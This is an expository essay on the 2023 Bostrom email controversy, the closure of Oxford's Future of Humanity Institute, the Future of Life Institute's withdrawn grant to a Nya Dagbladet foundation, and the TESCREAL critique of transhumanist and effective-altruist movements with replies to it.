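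The writer saw the apology as more evidence of poor judgement. Bostrom had apparently not shown it to anyone who might have questioned its tone, the slur or the passage on eugenics. The writer also thought openness to "race science" disqualified him as a director. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had recently resigned, citing Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice and basic decency.

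The post also predicted trouble with funders, but gave no evidence that any had withdrawn. This was the post's weakest point, because FHI was not short of money. The freeze had left much of FHI's largest grant unspent.

Some people who knew FHI agreed with the proposal. A former employee called it overdue and could not think of anyone who considered Bostrom a net benefit as a manager. Another commenter said that every current or recent staff member they knew wanted him to step down but was uncomfortable saying so. However, someone who worked there from 2018 to 2020 said they had never heard a colleague suggest that he step down, and was nervous about relying on rumours.

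Habryka opposed it. He considered Bostrom the main reason that FHI was a trustworthy place for research, and thought trustworthiness much harder to achieve than good administration. He said that stealing money, falsifying data or committing sexual assault would be grounds for Bostrom to go, but that this controversy was not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run FHI from 2011 to 2015, thought that Bostrom's vision and stubbornness had made the institute possible but also caused it difficulties. He suggested appointing a co-director.

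One commenter had favoured a new director a few months earlier but now wanted Bostrom to stay, to show that effective altruists support independent thinkers against bullying. Someone replied that if Bostrom had been unsuited to such an important job before the scandal, keeping him in it just to prove a point was indefensible. Others complained that the post was misleading because it accused Bostrom of "reusing" the slur, when he had reproduced his old email to condemn it.

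The case against Bostrom as a manager was strong enough without the apology. Including it gave people who had defended the apology a reason to defend his directorship too, and part of the discussion turned into another argument about race and IQ. One participant had heard from several people that the row had made Bostrom less likely to consider stepping down. He remained director. According to Ough, senior staff discussed letting him direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute, but this never happened.

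### Oxford's investigation

In January 2023, a spokesperson for Oxford told The Daily Beast that the university condemned the views in Bostrom's "communications" in the "strongest terms possible". The university and the faculty were still investigating the matter, the spokesperson said.

Cherwell reported a statement of 13 January in which the faculty's board wrote that it respects academic freedom and does not moderate its members' opinions, but has no room for hate speech. The board rejected the language of the email and the "views" that had come to light in the email and the apology. Unlike CEA, the faculty criticised the apology, but it did not specify which views it meant. It almost certainly did not mean Bostrom's view that unequal access to health care is unfair.

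The board's chair emailed the statement to all philosophy students with advice on where to find support, and the faculty planned to meet with them about racial equity. Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year student, told Cherwell that the email had "tainted" her time at Oxford and that she hoped the university would act. Deborah Ogunnoiki felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

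The university had suspended Bostrom. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI during the investigation. When his staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university refused to talk to them, saying this was a matter for the director.

The investigation ended in August 2023. The only public record of its findings appears to be an excerpt, dated 10 August, that Bostrom added to his apology. In it, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. The university also said it was encouraged that he had begun "a journey of deep and meaningful reflection".

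This is significant evidence in Bostrom's favour, since the investigators had months to consider the case and the university had already condemned his words. But the excerpt omits at least one passage, and does not show what evidence the investigators examined or whether they asked him if he still believed his 1996 claim. They also praised him for acknowledging the distress he had caused. The published apology does not acknowledge it, so he probably did so privately to the investigators, where the students he had upset could not read it.

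Oxford had condemned Bostrom publicly but left him to announce that it had found in his favour. Employers have good reasons to keep disciplinary matters confidential, but this gave people who doubted him little reason to change their minds. After FHI closed, the Center for Genetics and Society still wrote, in *End of the Future of Humanity*, that he "apparently" believed what he had written in 1996.

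Another British case ended differently in 2019, when a Cambridge college dismissed Noah Carl, a junior research fellow. More than a thousand people had signed an open letter, and the college had investigated his work on race and intelligence. That research was recent, whereas Bostrom had written his email long before and repudiated it.

### How FHI closed

FHI's decline began well before the email surfaced.

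| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The funder Open Philanthropy gives FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history |
| Late 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves to form an independent centre |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who created the programme for young researchers, resigns |
| June 2022 | FHI has shrunk to its size in 2017 |
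| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the email and his apology; Oxford investigates and suspends him |
| August 2023 | Bostrom returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the university had approved it. Ough adds that FHI had to abandon plans to expand its Covid-19 forecasts because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because FHI wanted to hire outside software engineers.

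The faculty had minor complaints too. Ough heard that it criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments, and that it once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card because FHI had forgotten to cancel it. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as good work. Philosophers at Oxford wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world and hired many people who were not philosophers.

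In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it to them. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but told Ough that it had set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said this was poorly received.

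When a forum user, Pablo (2024), shared Sandberg's report, former staff still disagreed about who was to blame for FHI's closure. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who had sent the 308 emails, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the largest cause was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing relations with the faculty. Sandberg admitted in the report that FHI had not invested enough in university politics and had made serious missteps in communicating with the rest of Oxford.

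FHI and the faculty probably both contributed to the closure. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about the future, outlasted FHI in the same faculty, so the faculty could work with such a group. But its research was closer to conventional academic philosophy, and FHI might have had trouble even under a more diplomatic director.

Oxford never publicly explained its decision to close the institute. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces the university's statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous and calls it a "non-statement". In it, Oxford called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers and said it expected others at the university to continue their work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied only that it regularly reviews how it organises its research.

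### What part the email played

Student journalists gave the controversy more prominence. Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* took its headline from Émile Torres's criticism of FHI's work and mentioned the racist email. The article also reported the administrative dispute, and it gave no evidence that the email had caused the closure.

The freeze began before the email became public, so the email cannot explain it. By the time Bostrom published his apology, FHI had lost most of its AI governance researchers and much of its administrative staff. Lewis Hammond, who worked there, told Ough that it had felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

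It is harder to rule out that the email influenced the faculty's decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and, when he asked, had said the email had nothing to do with it. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this account. Both parties had reasons to prefer the administrative explanation. Bostrom would not want to have brought down his own institute, and a university that had called his apology sincere could not easily close FHI because of the email. The section on FHI's final years in Sandberg's report does not mention the email.

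A former colleague told Ough that the email and the dispute over the apology had further harmed FHI's reputation. This cannot have helped FHI's staff, who spent months looking for a way to save the institute. They considered leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics faculty, and for much of that time their director could not speak to them.

At most, the evidence suggests that the email weakened an already failing institute and made it harder to rescue. At a pub gathering after FHI closed, Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, called the closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. FHI could well have closed even if nobody had found the email.

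### Bostrom after Oxford

Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book when he heard about the closure, and he later told Ough that it came as a relief. His *Deep Utopia*, about life in a world where advanced AI has solved most problems, came out in 2024. Asked what he would do next, he said, "I feel I've had my fill of academia."

A former colleague of Bostrom's had already registered a company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in August 2023, the month Oxford ended its investigation. Bostrom's *Media resources and contact information* page describes him as its founder and director of research.

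Journalists still seek Bostrom's opinion on AI. In September 2025, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* his view that the world was on course for machines as intelligent as people. The article called the email "very racist" but the episode a "minor controversy", and mentioned FHI's closure separately. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reported his estimate that advanced AI could eventually help raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years.

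## The Future of Life Institute's withdrawn grant

On 13 January 2023, four days after the date on Bostrom's apology, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had promised $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right website. Some people on the EA Forum confused FLI with Bostrom's FHI, a separate organization. FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, founded it in 2014 with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others to reduce extreme risks from AI, nuclear weapons and other technologies.

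FLI never paid the foundation anything, and the racist statements came from Nya Dagbladet, not FLI. Critics asked how well FLI had checked the foundation before promising it money. Criticism of research charities is often about whose money they accept, as it later was with Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to AI researchers.

### What Expo found

Markus Andersson founded Nya Dagbladet in 2012, after holding a leading position in the far-right National Democrats party. The site's ideology is "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups must live in separate territories. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, Andersson published an editorial disputing that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. Before Sweden's 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

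In August 2022 the editors set up the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, with the stated purpose of promoting independent journalism, and applied to Dalarna County to register it. An official doubted that its starting capital of about $9,500 was enough. In early September Andersson answered that an American foundation had approved a $100,000 grant, and the county also received a letter of intent signed by Tegmark. The county replied that it could not consider money that had not yet been granted. It registered the foundation on 20 October, after telling the editors to revise the foundation's stated purpose. The letter was by then a public record, and Expo obtained it.

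Expo sent Tegmark questions on 15 December. He replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." When Expo showed him the letter, he stopped answering. His mother had died that day, and Anthony Aguirre, another member of FLI's board, told Expo that personal circumstances probably explained his silence. Aguirre confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to. On 23 December, a law firm wrote to Expo that FLI had decided this before receiving any of the magazine's questions.

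### The seven steps

On 18 January 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal*, in which it divided its grantmaking into seven steps and explained how far this proposal had got.

| Step | What happened to the foundation's proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Receive the proposal | FLI received it in 2022, as one of scores that year |
| 2. Evaluate and vet it | FLI classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment |
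| 3. Decide that FLI intends to make a grant | FLI decided in favour |
| 4. Tell the applicant | FLI did so in August 2022 |
| 5. Carry out further due diligence | FLI found ethnopluralism endorsed in Nya Dagbladet and rejected the proposal in November |
| 6. Send a binding grant agreement | Not reached |
| 7. Pay | Not reached |

FLI concluded that its vetting had been insufficient but that its due diligence had worked. It had liked the proposal because the institute funds media projects about nuclear war and AI, and because Nya Dagbladet was one of the few Swedish newspapers to oppose stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. FLI said it missed the newspaper's extremism because the newspaper played it down and because people now use labels such as "far-right" so loosely that FLI thought many such accusations questionable.

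The first excuse has some merit. Forum users who looked at the site's front page that week mostly found conspiracy theories and populism, and some doubted that "pro-Nazi" was a fair description until others found the editorials. But Andersson's editorial on the Holocaust had been online for more than two years. In the forum discussion *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, titotal, who had also criticised Bostrom's apology, estimated that half an hour of searching would have turned up at least some of this material. Language was not an obstacle either, since Tegmark is Swedish.

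The second excuse is a reason to read what a newspaper has published, because someone who has read the editorial can judge the paper without relying on anyone's label for it.

No one outside FLI has publicly confirmed that it rejected the proposal in November. FLI did not publish the rejection, and Andersson refused to answer journalists' questions. But Expo reported no evidence that FLI still planned to pay when the magazine first wrote.

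### What the letter promised

In the letter, Tegmark wrote that FLI had "approved a grant" of $100,000. He explained that American law allowed FLI to fund only non-profit organisations. He said FLI intended to transfer the money "promptly" once the foundation had registered, which was the only condition he named.

In its statement, FLI described the letter as an initial expression of intent that was never meant to be binding. It said it usually told applicants of its intent by informal email, but this applicant had asked for a letter, and that funders often issue such letters on request.

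Critics on the forum thought FLI had misled someone. If registration was the only remaining condition, FLI had been ready to pay a Holocaust-denying newspaper's foundation and was now inventing a further check. If FLI had always planned another check, the letter gave the county a false impression. One critic said that when a job offer depends on a background check, the employer says so in the offer.

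FLI's defenders answered that people can sincerely intend to do something and then change their minds when they learn more. They argued that most grants presumably pass due diligence, so FLI had no reason to expect trouble when it wrote the letter. One defender said that a local effective altruism group had received a similar approval and was then sent due diligence forms.

A CEA employee, speaking personally, was still not satisfied. The employee thought due diligence normally covered formalities, such as whether a funder can legally pay a recipient and whether the recipient is who they say they are. If FLI often withdrew grants after telling applicants about them, it would raise false hopes and have to explain itself each time. The employee suspected something had gone badly wrong with this proposal at an earlier step.

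Two pieces of evidence support FLI's account of its procedure. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) shows that in its first grant programme it publicly announced its grant recommendations on 1 July, then did due diligence, and paid on 1 September. So FLI had followed this order for years. The foundation also met the letter's only condition on 20 October, yet FLI had still not paid when it rejected the proposal in November. One would expect this delay if there was another check, though FLI may just have been slow.

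FLI was probably telling the truth about its procedure, but the letter was still misleading. Even if it was non-binding, it left out step 5, a condition that mattered to the county and that the county could not have known about. An applicant who asks for a formal letter probably wants to show it to someone. The county gave the promise no weight, though, so the letter did not help the foundation register.

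FLI could have avoided the problem by briefly stating that the grant was conditional. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals AI governance*, for example, states that awards are "conditional on completing legal due diligence prior to payment".

### Tegmark's brother

The only link Expo found between Tegmark and Nya Dagbladet was his brother, the journalist Per Shapiro. Shapiro had written for the site several times, and it listed episodes of his podcast, Folkets Radio. Tegmark had been a guest on the podcast and had recommended it on Twitter. Tegmark was one of the three members of FLI's grants team.

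FLI denied nepotism. It said that Nya Dagbladet had never paid Shapiro, that the proposal requested no money for him, and that his podcast carried no advertising, so he earned nothing when the site linked to it. Tegmark told VICE World News that his brother "was shocked by the recent revelations of extremism" and planned to have nothing more to do with the site.

This addresses whether Shapiro would have profited, and there is no evidence that he would have. But Expo had also asked Shapiro whether he had been involved in contacts between the site and FLI, and he replied, "I have no comment on that." FLI did not address this in its statement either. If Shapiro introduced the editors to FLI, that would help explain why such an unlikely applicant got through the first vetting, since people tend to check less carefully when a relative vouches for someone. It would not show that either brother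 knew about the editorials. FLI could have settled the matter by saying who brought in the proposal and whether Tegmark took part in the decision.

### Two statements and an impatient forum

Before FLI published its full statement, Tegmark posted a shorter one on the EA Forum on 14 January, after returning from his mother's memorial service. In the shorter statement, FLI complained that Expo had named Elon Musk, an FLI donor, in its headline. It pointed out that the Swedish government had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021, and that FLI had given the newspaper nothing. FLI also wrote that it "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. It condemned racism in general but did not call Nya Dagbladet racist.

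The comparison with the government was a poor defence. Swedes on the forum explained that the state's press subsidies are politically neutral, so a subsidy is not an endorsement. By its own account, FLI had also already rejected the foundation because of the newspaper's ideology. Like Bostrom, FLI had used much of its first public response to complain about how others were treating it.

Two days later Tegmark added that FLI found Nazi and pro-Nazi groups "despicable" and regretted not understanding the foundation sooner. The full statement left out the subsidy and the refusal to apologise. FLI now wrote that it deeply regretted any damage it might have done to its community's confidence in it.

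Some of FLI's critics also had regrets. Hashim of CEA had written in a personal capacity that the story was "absolutely horrifying" if true, and that he did not understand why FLI had not fully explained itself. Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled an hour-by-hour timeline. It showed that Hashim posted this six hours after Expo's article appeared and less than two and a half hours after anyone first mentioned the article on the forum. Bensinger said the speed people demanded was absurd.

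Hashim apologised, explaining that he had been upset so soon after the Bostrom email and had wanted other non-white members to know that effective altruism was not racist. Others replied that FLI had known for a month that Expo was working on the story and should have had a better statement ready. Hashim had expected an answer on the forum too soon, but the criticism of FLI was also fair, because it had had plenty of time to prepare one.

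One participant saw a double standard. Some forum users had defended Bostrom's apology because its sentences were literally true. Hashim's sentences were also literally defensible, since he had condemned FLI only if the report was correct, but nobody defended him on those grounds. Someone replied that avoiding false statements is not the same as trying to find the truth. The first participant agreed and thought the same standard should apply to Bostrom.

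### What FLI changed

FLI promised more internal review of proposals and, where appropriate, external review. It also said it would ask applicants for more information about their organisation, its staff and its history before moving to later steps, unless they were already well known to FLI or "clearly unexceptionable", such as a major university.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) published rules since then are partly consistent with this promise. For a 2024 programme, FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* asked applicants for evidence of tax-exempt status, a statement of their track record and the CVs of senior staff. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals. When FLI paid through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which a donor recommends grants, that charity did its own due diligence.

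The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, the rules for a 2025 programme, had similar requirements. The "letter of intent" was now a short first application written by the applicant, and no longer a promise of money. But FLI still planned to do some of its due diligence on foreign organisations after approving their grants.

These rules don't prove that the scandal caused the changes, since FLI had already used two rounds of proposals in 2015. A CV and track record mainly show whether someone can do the work, and Andersson could truthfully have listed ten years as a newspaper editor. An outside reviewer who knew the Swedish press would have been more likely to stop him.

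The Future of Life Institute's general grant rules, set out on its *Grantmaking work* page, now exclude unsolicited requests and bar funding for anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. The second rule might have excluded Nya Dagbladet, which had published the names and pictures of officials after the Swedish press authority refused it a subsidy in 2020. According to Expo, staff at the authority felt threatened. But the rule does not cover Holocaust denial or ethnopluralism, and the page does not mention checks on an applicant's history.

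Nor does the page for the Future of Life Institute's current media funding, the *Digital Media Accelerator*. The accelerator requires creators to disclose FLI's support, which lets the public notice a bad choice, but only after FLI has made it. FLI may well carry out checks that it does not publish.

### What earlier checks cost

A funder can check applicants at several points, and the time this takes depends mainly on how many it examines. Suppose 80 organisations apply and the funder wants to support ten. A half-hour search on every applicant takes 40 hours, about one working week. A full day's investigation of every applicant takes 80 days, but only ten if the funder waits until it has chosen its ten favourites. So it makes sense to run a brief search on every applicant at the start and investigate the likely winners later. Funders can also adjust the effort to the stakes, as Open Philanthropy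 did by looking more deeply into larger grants.

FLI could also have completed step 5 before step 4. It would have investigated the same proposals, so this would not have required more checks. Applicants would have waited longer for an answer, but they would not have planned around money they might not receive, and no one could have shown a premature promise to a government office. *Our grantmaking process* describes how another AI safety fund also separates the two judgements. Fund managers score a proposal from −5 to +5, and if the average is high enough, other reviewers carry out due diligence.

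A new foundation has no history, so a funder has to check its founders. That can put unfamiliar applicants at a disadvantage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* warns that applications may take longer if the applicant has no institution or is from a country that scores badly on an index of perceived corruption, where the foundation does more due diligence. Exempting "clearly unexceptionable" applicants such as major universities has a similar effect.

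One forum user feared that the uproar over FLI would make funders too cautious to take a chance on promising newcomers or on good ideas that look bad. A funder will often make this mistake if it rejects every applicant whom a web search links to a scandal. It can reduce the risk by reading the original material and letting the applicant respond before deciding. Such screening is still a much narrower precaution than abandoning a whole cause, as some funders later did.

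## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see statements like Bostrom's as signs of a shared ideology, which they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many critics of Bostrom's email instead treated it as one man's failing, and FLI blamed poor vetting for its promise to Nya Dagbladet's foundation. If Gebru and Torres are right, apologies and stricter grant rules won't remove the cause of such incidents.

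Gebru heads the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Torres used to be a longtermist philosopher. They began using the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They wanted to know why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a machine that could do almost any task people can. They concluded that the effort grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition by way of transhumanism. They relied on leading figures' writings, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

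### Why Gebru and Torres group seven movements together

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows the paper closely and lists evidence for each movement. The main advocate of cosmism is Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI.

| Movement | Central idea | Evidence that Gebru and Torres cite |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed human limits | Julian Huxley promoted both transhumanism and eugenics |
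| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | In 1996, leading figures on the mailing list ranked races by intelligence |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk |
| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through space and remake the universe | Goertzel wanted to create "transhuman AGI" |
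| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Leading figures cited Charles Murray with approval |
| Effective altruism | Calculation can show how to do the most good | CEA tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

The movements share many leading figures. Globaia lists Bostrom under four of them and Yudkowsky under three, and between them the two appear under every movement except cosmism. Goertzel connects cosmism to the others, since he was also a transhumanist and took part in Extropianism.

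They also share donors. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's backing for the AI company DeepMind after the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested early. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud. One of Globaia's examples is much weaker, because the $5.16 million grant it lists under Musk's company xAI went from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

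Gebru and Torres also point to a shared picture of the future, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres places both Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in the tradition. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone if companies build it under anything like current conditions, whereas Andreessen considers that very unlikely. Truthdig noted that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time.

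This is good evidence that a small group of founders and donors connected the movements. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary members, and Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views.

### Eugenics, IQ and "dysgenic pressures"

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton started the first in nineteenth-century Britain, hoping to produce a "highly-gifted race of men" through carefully chosen marriages over several generations. First-wave eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. The second wave began around 1990, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation.

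Supporters of genetic enhancement say they reject the prejudices of first-wave eugenics, as Bostrom did in his *Transhumanist FAQ*. Gebru and Torres doubt that the second wave differs so much from the first, because they find the same preoccupation with intelligence in both. In the first wave, for example, Galton wrote a novel about a utopia whose inhabitants had to pass mental tests before they could have children.

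The critics' most concrete recent evidence is a score from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) called "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV, which Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described in 2023. A person with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only people with an IQ above 120, about 9 per cent of people on a standard scale, could gain any. The score also gave low values to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI. It is evidence about IQ, not race, and CEA may never have relied on it. But it is stronger evidence than a remark on a mailing list, because someone at a leading organisation designed it as a way to value people.

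Bostrom's influential 2002 paper on existential risk mentioned "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people would have more children, so this eugenic idea was present when the field began. The remark did not mention race. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology supports a broader version of the criticism, concluding that transhumanists' visions of the future confine intelligence to particular "civilisational, racialised" forms of life and thought.

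Gebru and Torres go further and write, in a passage quoted by Jaiswal, that the discriminatory attitudes of first-wave eugenicists are "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". Their examples do not establish this. The huge Extropians archive contains a few racist messages by prominent subscribers, but these do not show how many others agreed, and Greg Burch and Max More rejected racism on the same list. Approving references to Murray are also ambiguous. Scott Alexander's reference was about poverty, although his private emails were more sympathetic to the racial claim.

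### Who is harmed

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI hurts people now, especially those from marginalised groups. On safety, they argue that engineers can test a tool made for one purpose but cannot design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. In 2022, Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

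General systems also require enormous amounts of data and energy. Developers are less likely to examine data on that scale. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Low-paid workers filter such material. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

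Gebru and Torres also argue that large AI companies draw funding away from smaller ones. A manager at Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, yet the large models performed poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". They also accuse companies of using talk of future extinction to present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for what their products already do.

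*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends this criticism to anti-Blackness in AI safety. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the "Man" whom TESCREAL utopias would liberate does not include Black people. It also argues that fear of an apocalypse has made believers want to be the first to build AGI, rather than deterring them from trying.

The harms to workers and small companies do not depend on anyone's ideology, since a company that cared only about profit could also pay low wages or neglect its data. The argument about testing does not depend on ideology either, but it is easy to overstate. Testers can check a general system for particular dangers even if they can't anticipate every use.

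### Brennan on premises and beliefs

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the analysis. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent life descended from humans should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who disagree about policy but both accept elections. An outsider would need to know the shared assumptions to understand the argument.

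Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, also asked Torres in an interview for Mindplex Magazine whether many people accept the whole bundle. Nobody seems to have counted how many do. *Against Contractionism*, also in Mindplex, criticizes the label for attributing any adherent's worst ideas to all of them.

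Gebru and Torres can answer that their claim is about the people who set the direction of the AGI race and fund it. That answer applies to Bostrom and Thiel, but it does not justify treating a malaria researcher who attends an EA conference as an adherent of all seven movements, and Torres's summary of the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* describes the seven as a single movement.

Brennan also defends the movements' strange thought experiments. Torres had criticised Bostrom for arguing that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of all kinds discuss repugnant cases, and that many longtermists regard conclusions like Bostrom's as a paradox to solve. People who work on AI risk usually do so because they think the danger is substantial and close. Brennan therefore sees the main disagreement as factual, since whether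 someone gives AI priority over climate change depends on whether they think it could cause extinction within 30 years.

Climate change is a useful test of this view. Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that it will cause human extinction. Brennan argues that anyone who gave great weight to future generations would want more drastic climate action than most governments take. Longtermists put other risks first because they consider those risks even larger.

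Brennan ends the essay by attacking Torres's politics. Torres had proposed slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. This is a fair question about Torres's other essays, but it does not answer the First Monday paper, which calls for different AI systems. Brennan mostly discusses Torres's work and does not address the claim that these ideologies descend from eugenics.

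### Hughes and Sennesh on conspiracy theories and the left

James Hughes had acknowledged the movement's problem with racists in 2002, when he warned of "neo-Nazi" transhumanism. But in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", he and the researcher Eli Sennesh argued that Gebru and Torres were wrong to present the seven philosophies as one reactionary bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite. They saw this as a conspiracy theory and thought it had cast suspicion on all serious thinking about the future.

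Hughes and Sennesh shared some of the criticisms, especially of the elites. They mainly objected that each philosophy also had a progressive wing. Hughes has spent years in the progressive wing of transhumanism. *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (2021) describes how he came to technology politics through the German Greens and the traditional left. His Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies still promotes this "technoprogressive" position, and its *MAY DAY! 2026* (2026) reported discussions of universal basic income, progressive taxes and more democratic control of AI. Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing against the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

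The existence of left-wing transhumanists disproves any claim that transhumanism must lead to right-wing politics or racism. It does less to weaken an argument about influence, because Thiel and Musk financed leading AI companies, while Hughes's institute does not finance them.

The accusation of conspiracy theorising also fits some critics better than others. Gebru and Torres name the people involved and cite public statements and reported investments. Those connections can matter even if nobody plotted in secret. But Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and says its leaders and funders aim to make transhumanism seem like a natural extension of foreign aid. Overlapping membership alone can't prove this claim about hidden intentions.

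### Torres on "digital eugenics"

Since the paper appeared, Torres has increasingly emphasized the replacement of the whole human species. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres writes that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others, while transhumanists like Thiel want to create a new species. "Digital eugenicists" would abandon biology altogether. They could do this by uploading human minds to computers or building separate AIs that take over.

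Torres rejects the idea that people could survive by uploading their minds. If a computer can run two copies of a mind and one of them dies, Torres argues, the person would be both dead and alive, which makes no sense. Torres concludes that an upload would be someone or something else, and that a species that uploaded itself would have died out.

In the essay, Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people who say they oppose human extinction mean only the final kind, because they count posthumans as part of humanity. Torres calls their position "pro-extinctionism".

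The distinction is useful, and some of the people Torres quotes do hold the view. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humans should engineer their own extinction if artificial creatures could use the planet's resources to live better lives. Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on AI successors in San Francisco in June 2025, wants to create a "posthuman intelligence" that people would gladly let determine the future. He said researchers from all the top Western laboratories had attended, though attending doesn't mean they agreed with him.

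Torres's case against others is weaker. Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes. Altman signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading, which suggests that he wants to live longer, not that he wants everyone else to die. Yudkowsky said he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life. That is startling even as a hypothetical, but he thinks companies don't have a reliable way to create such superintelligences, and he campaigns for them to stop trying to build superintelligence.

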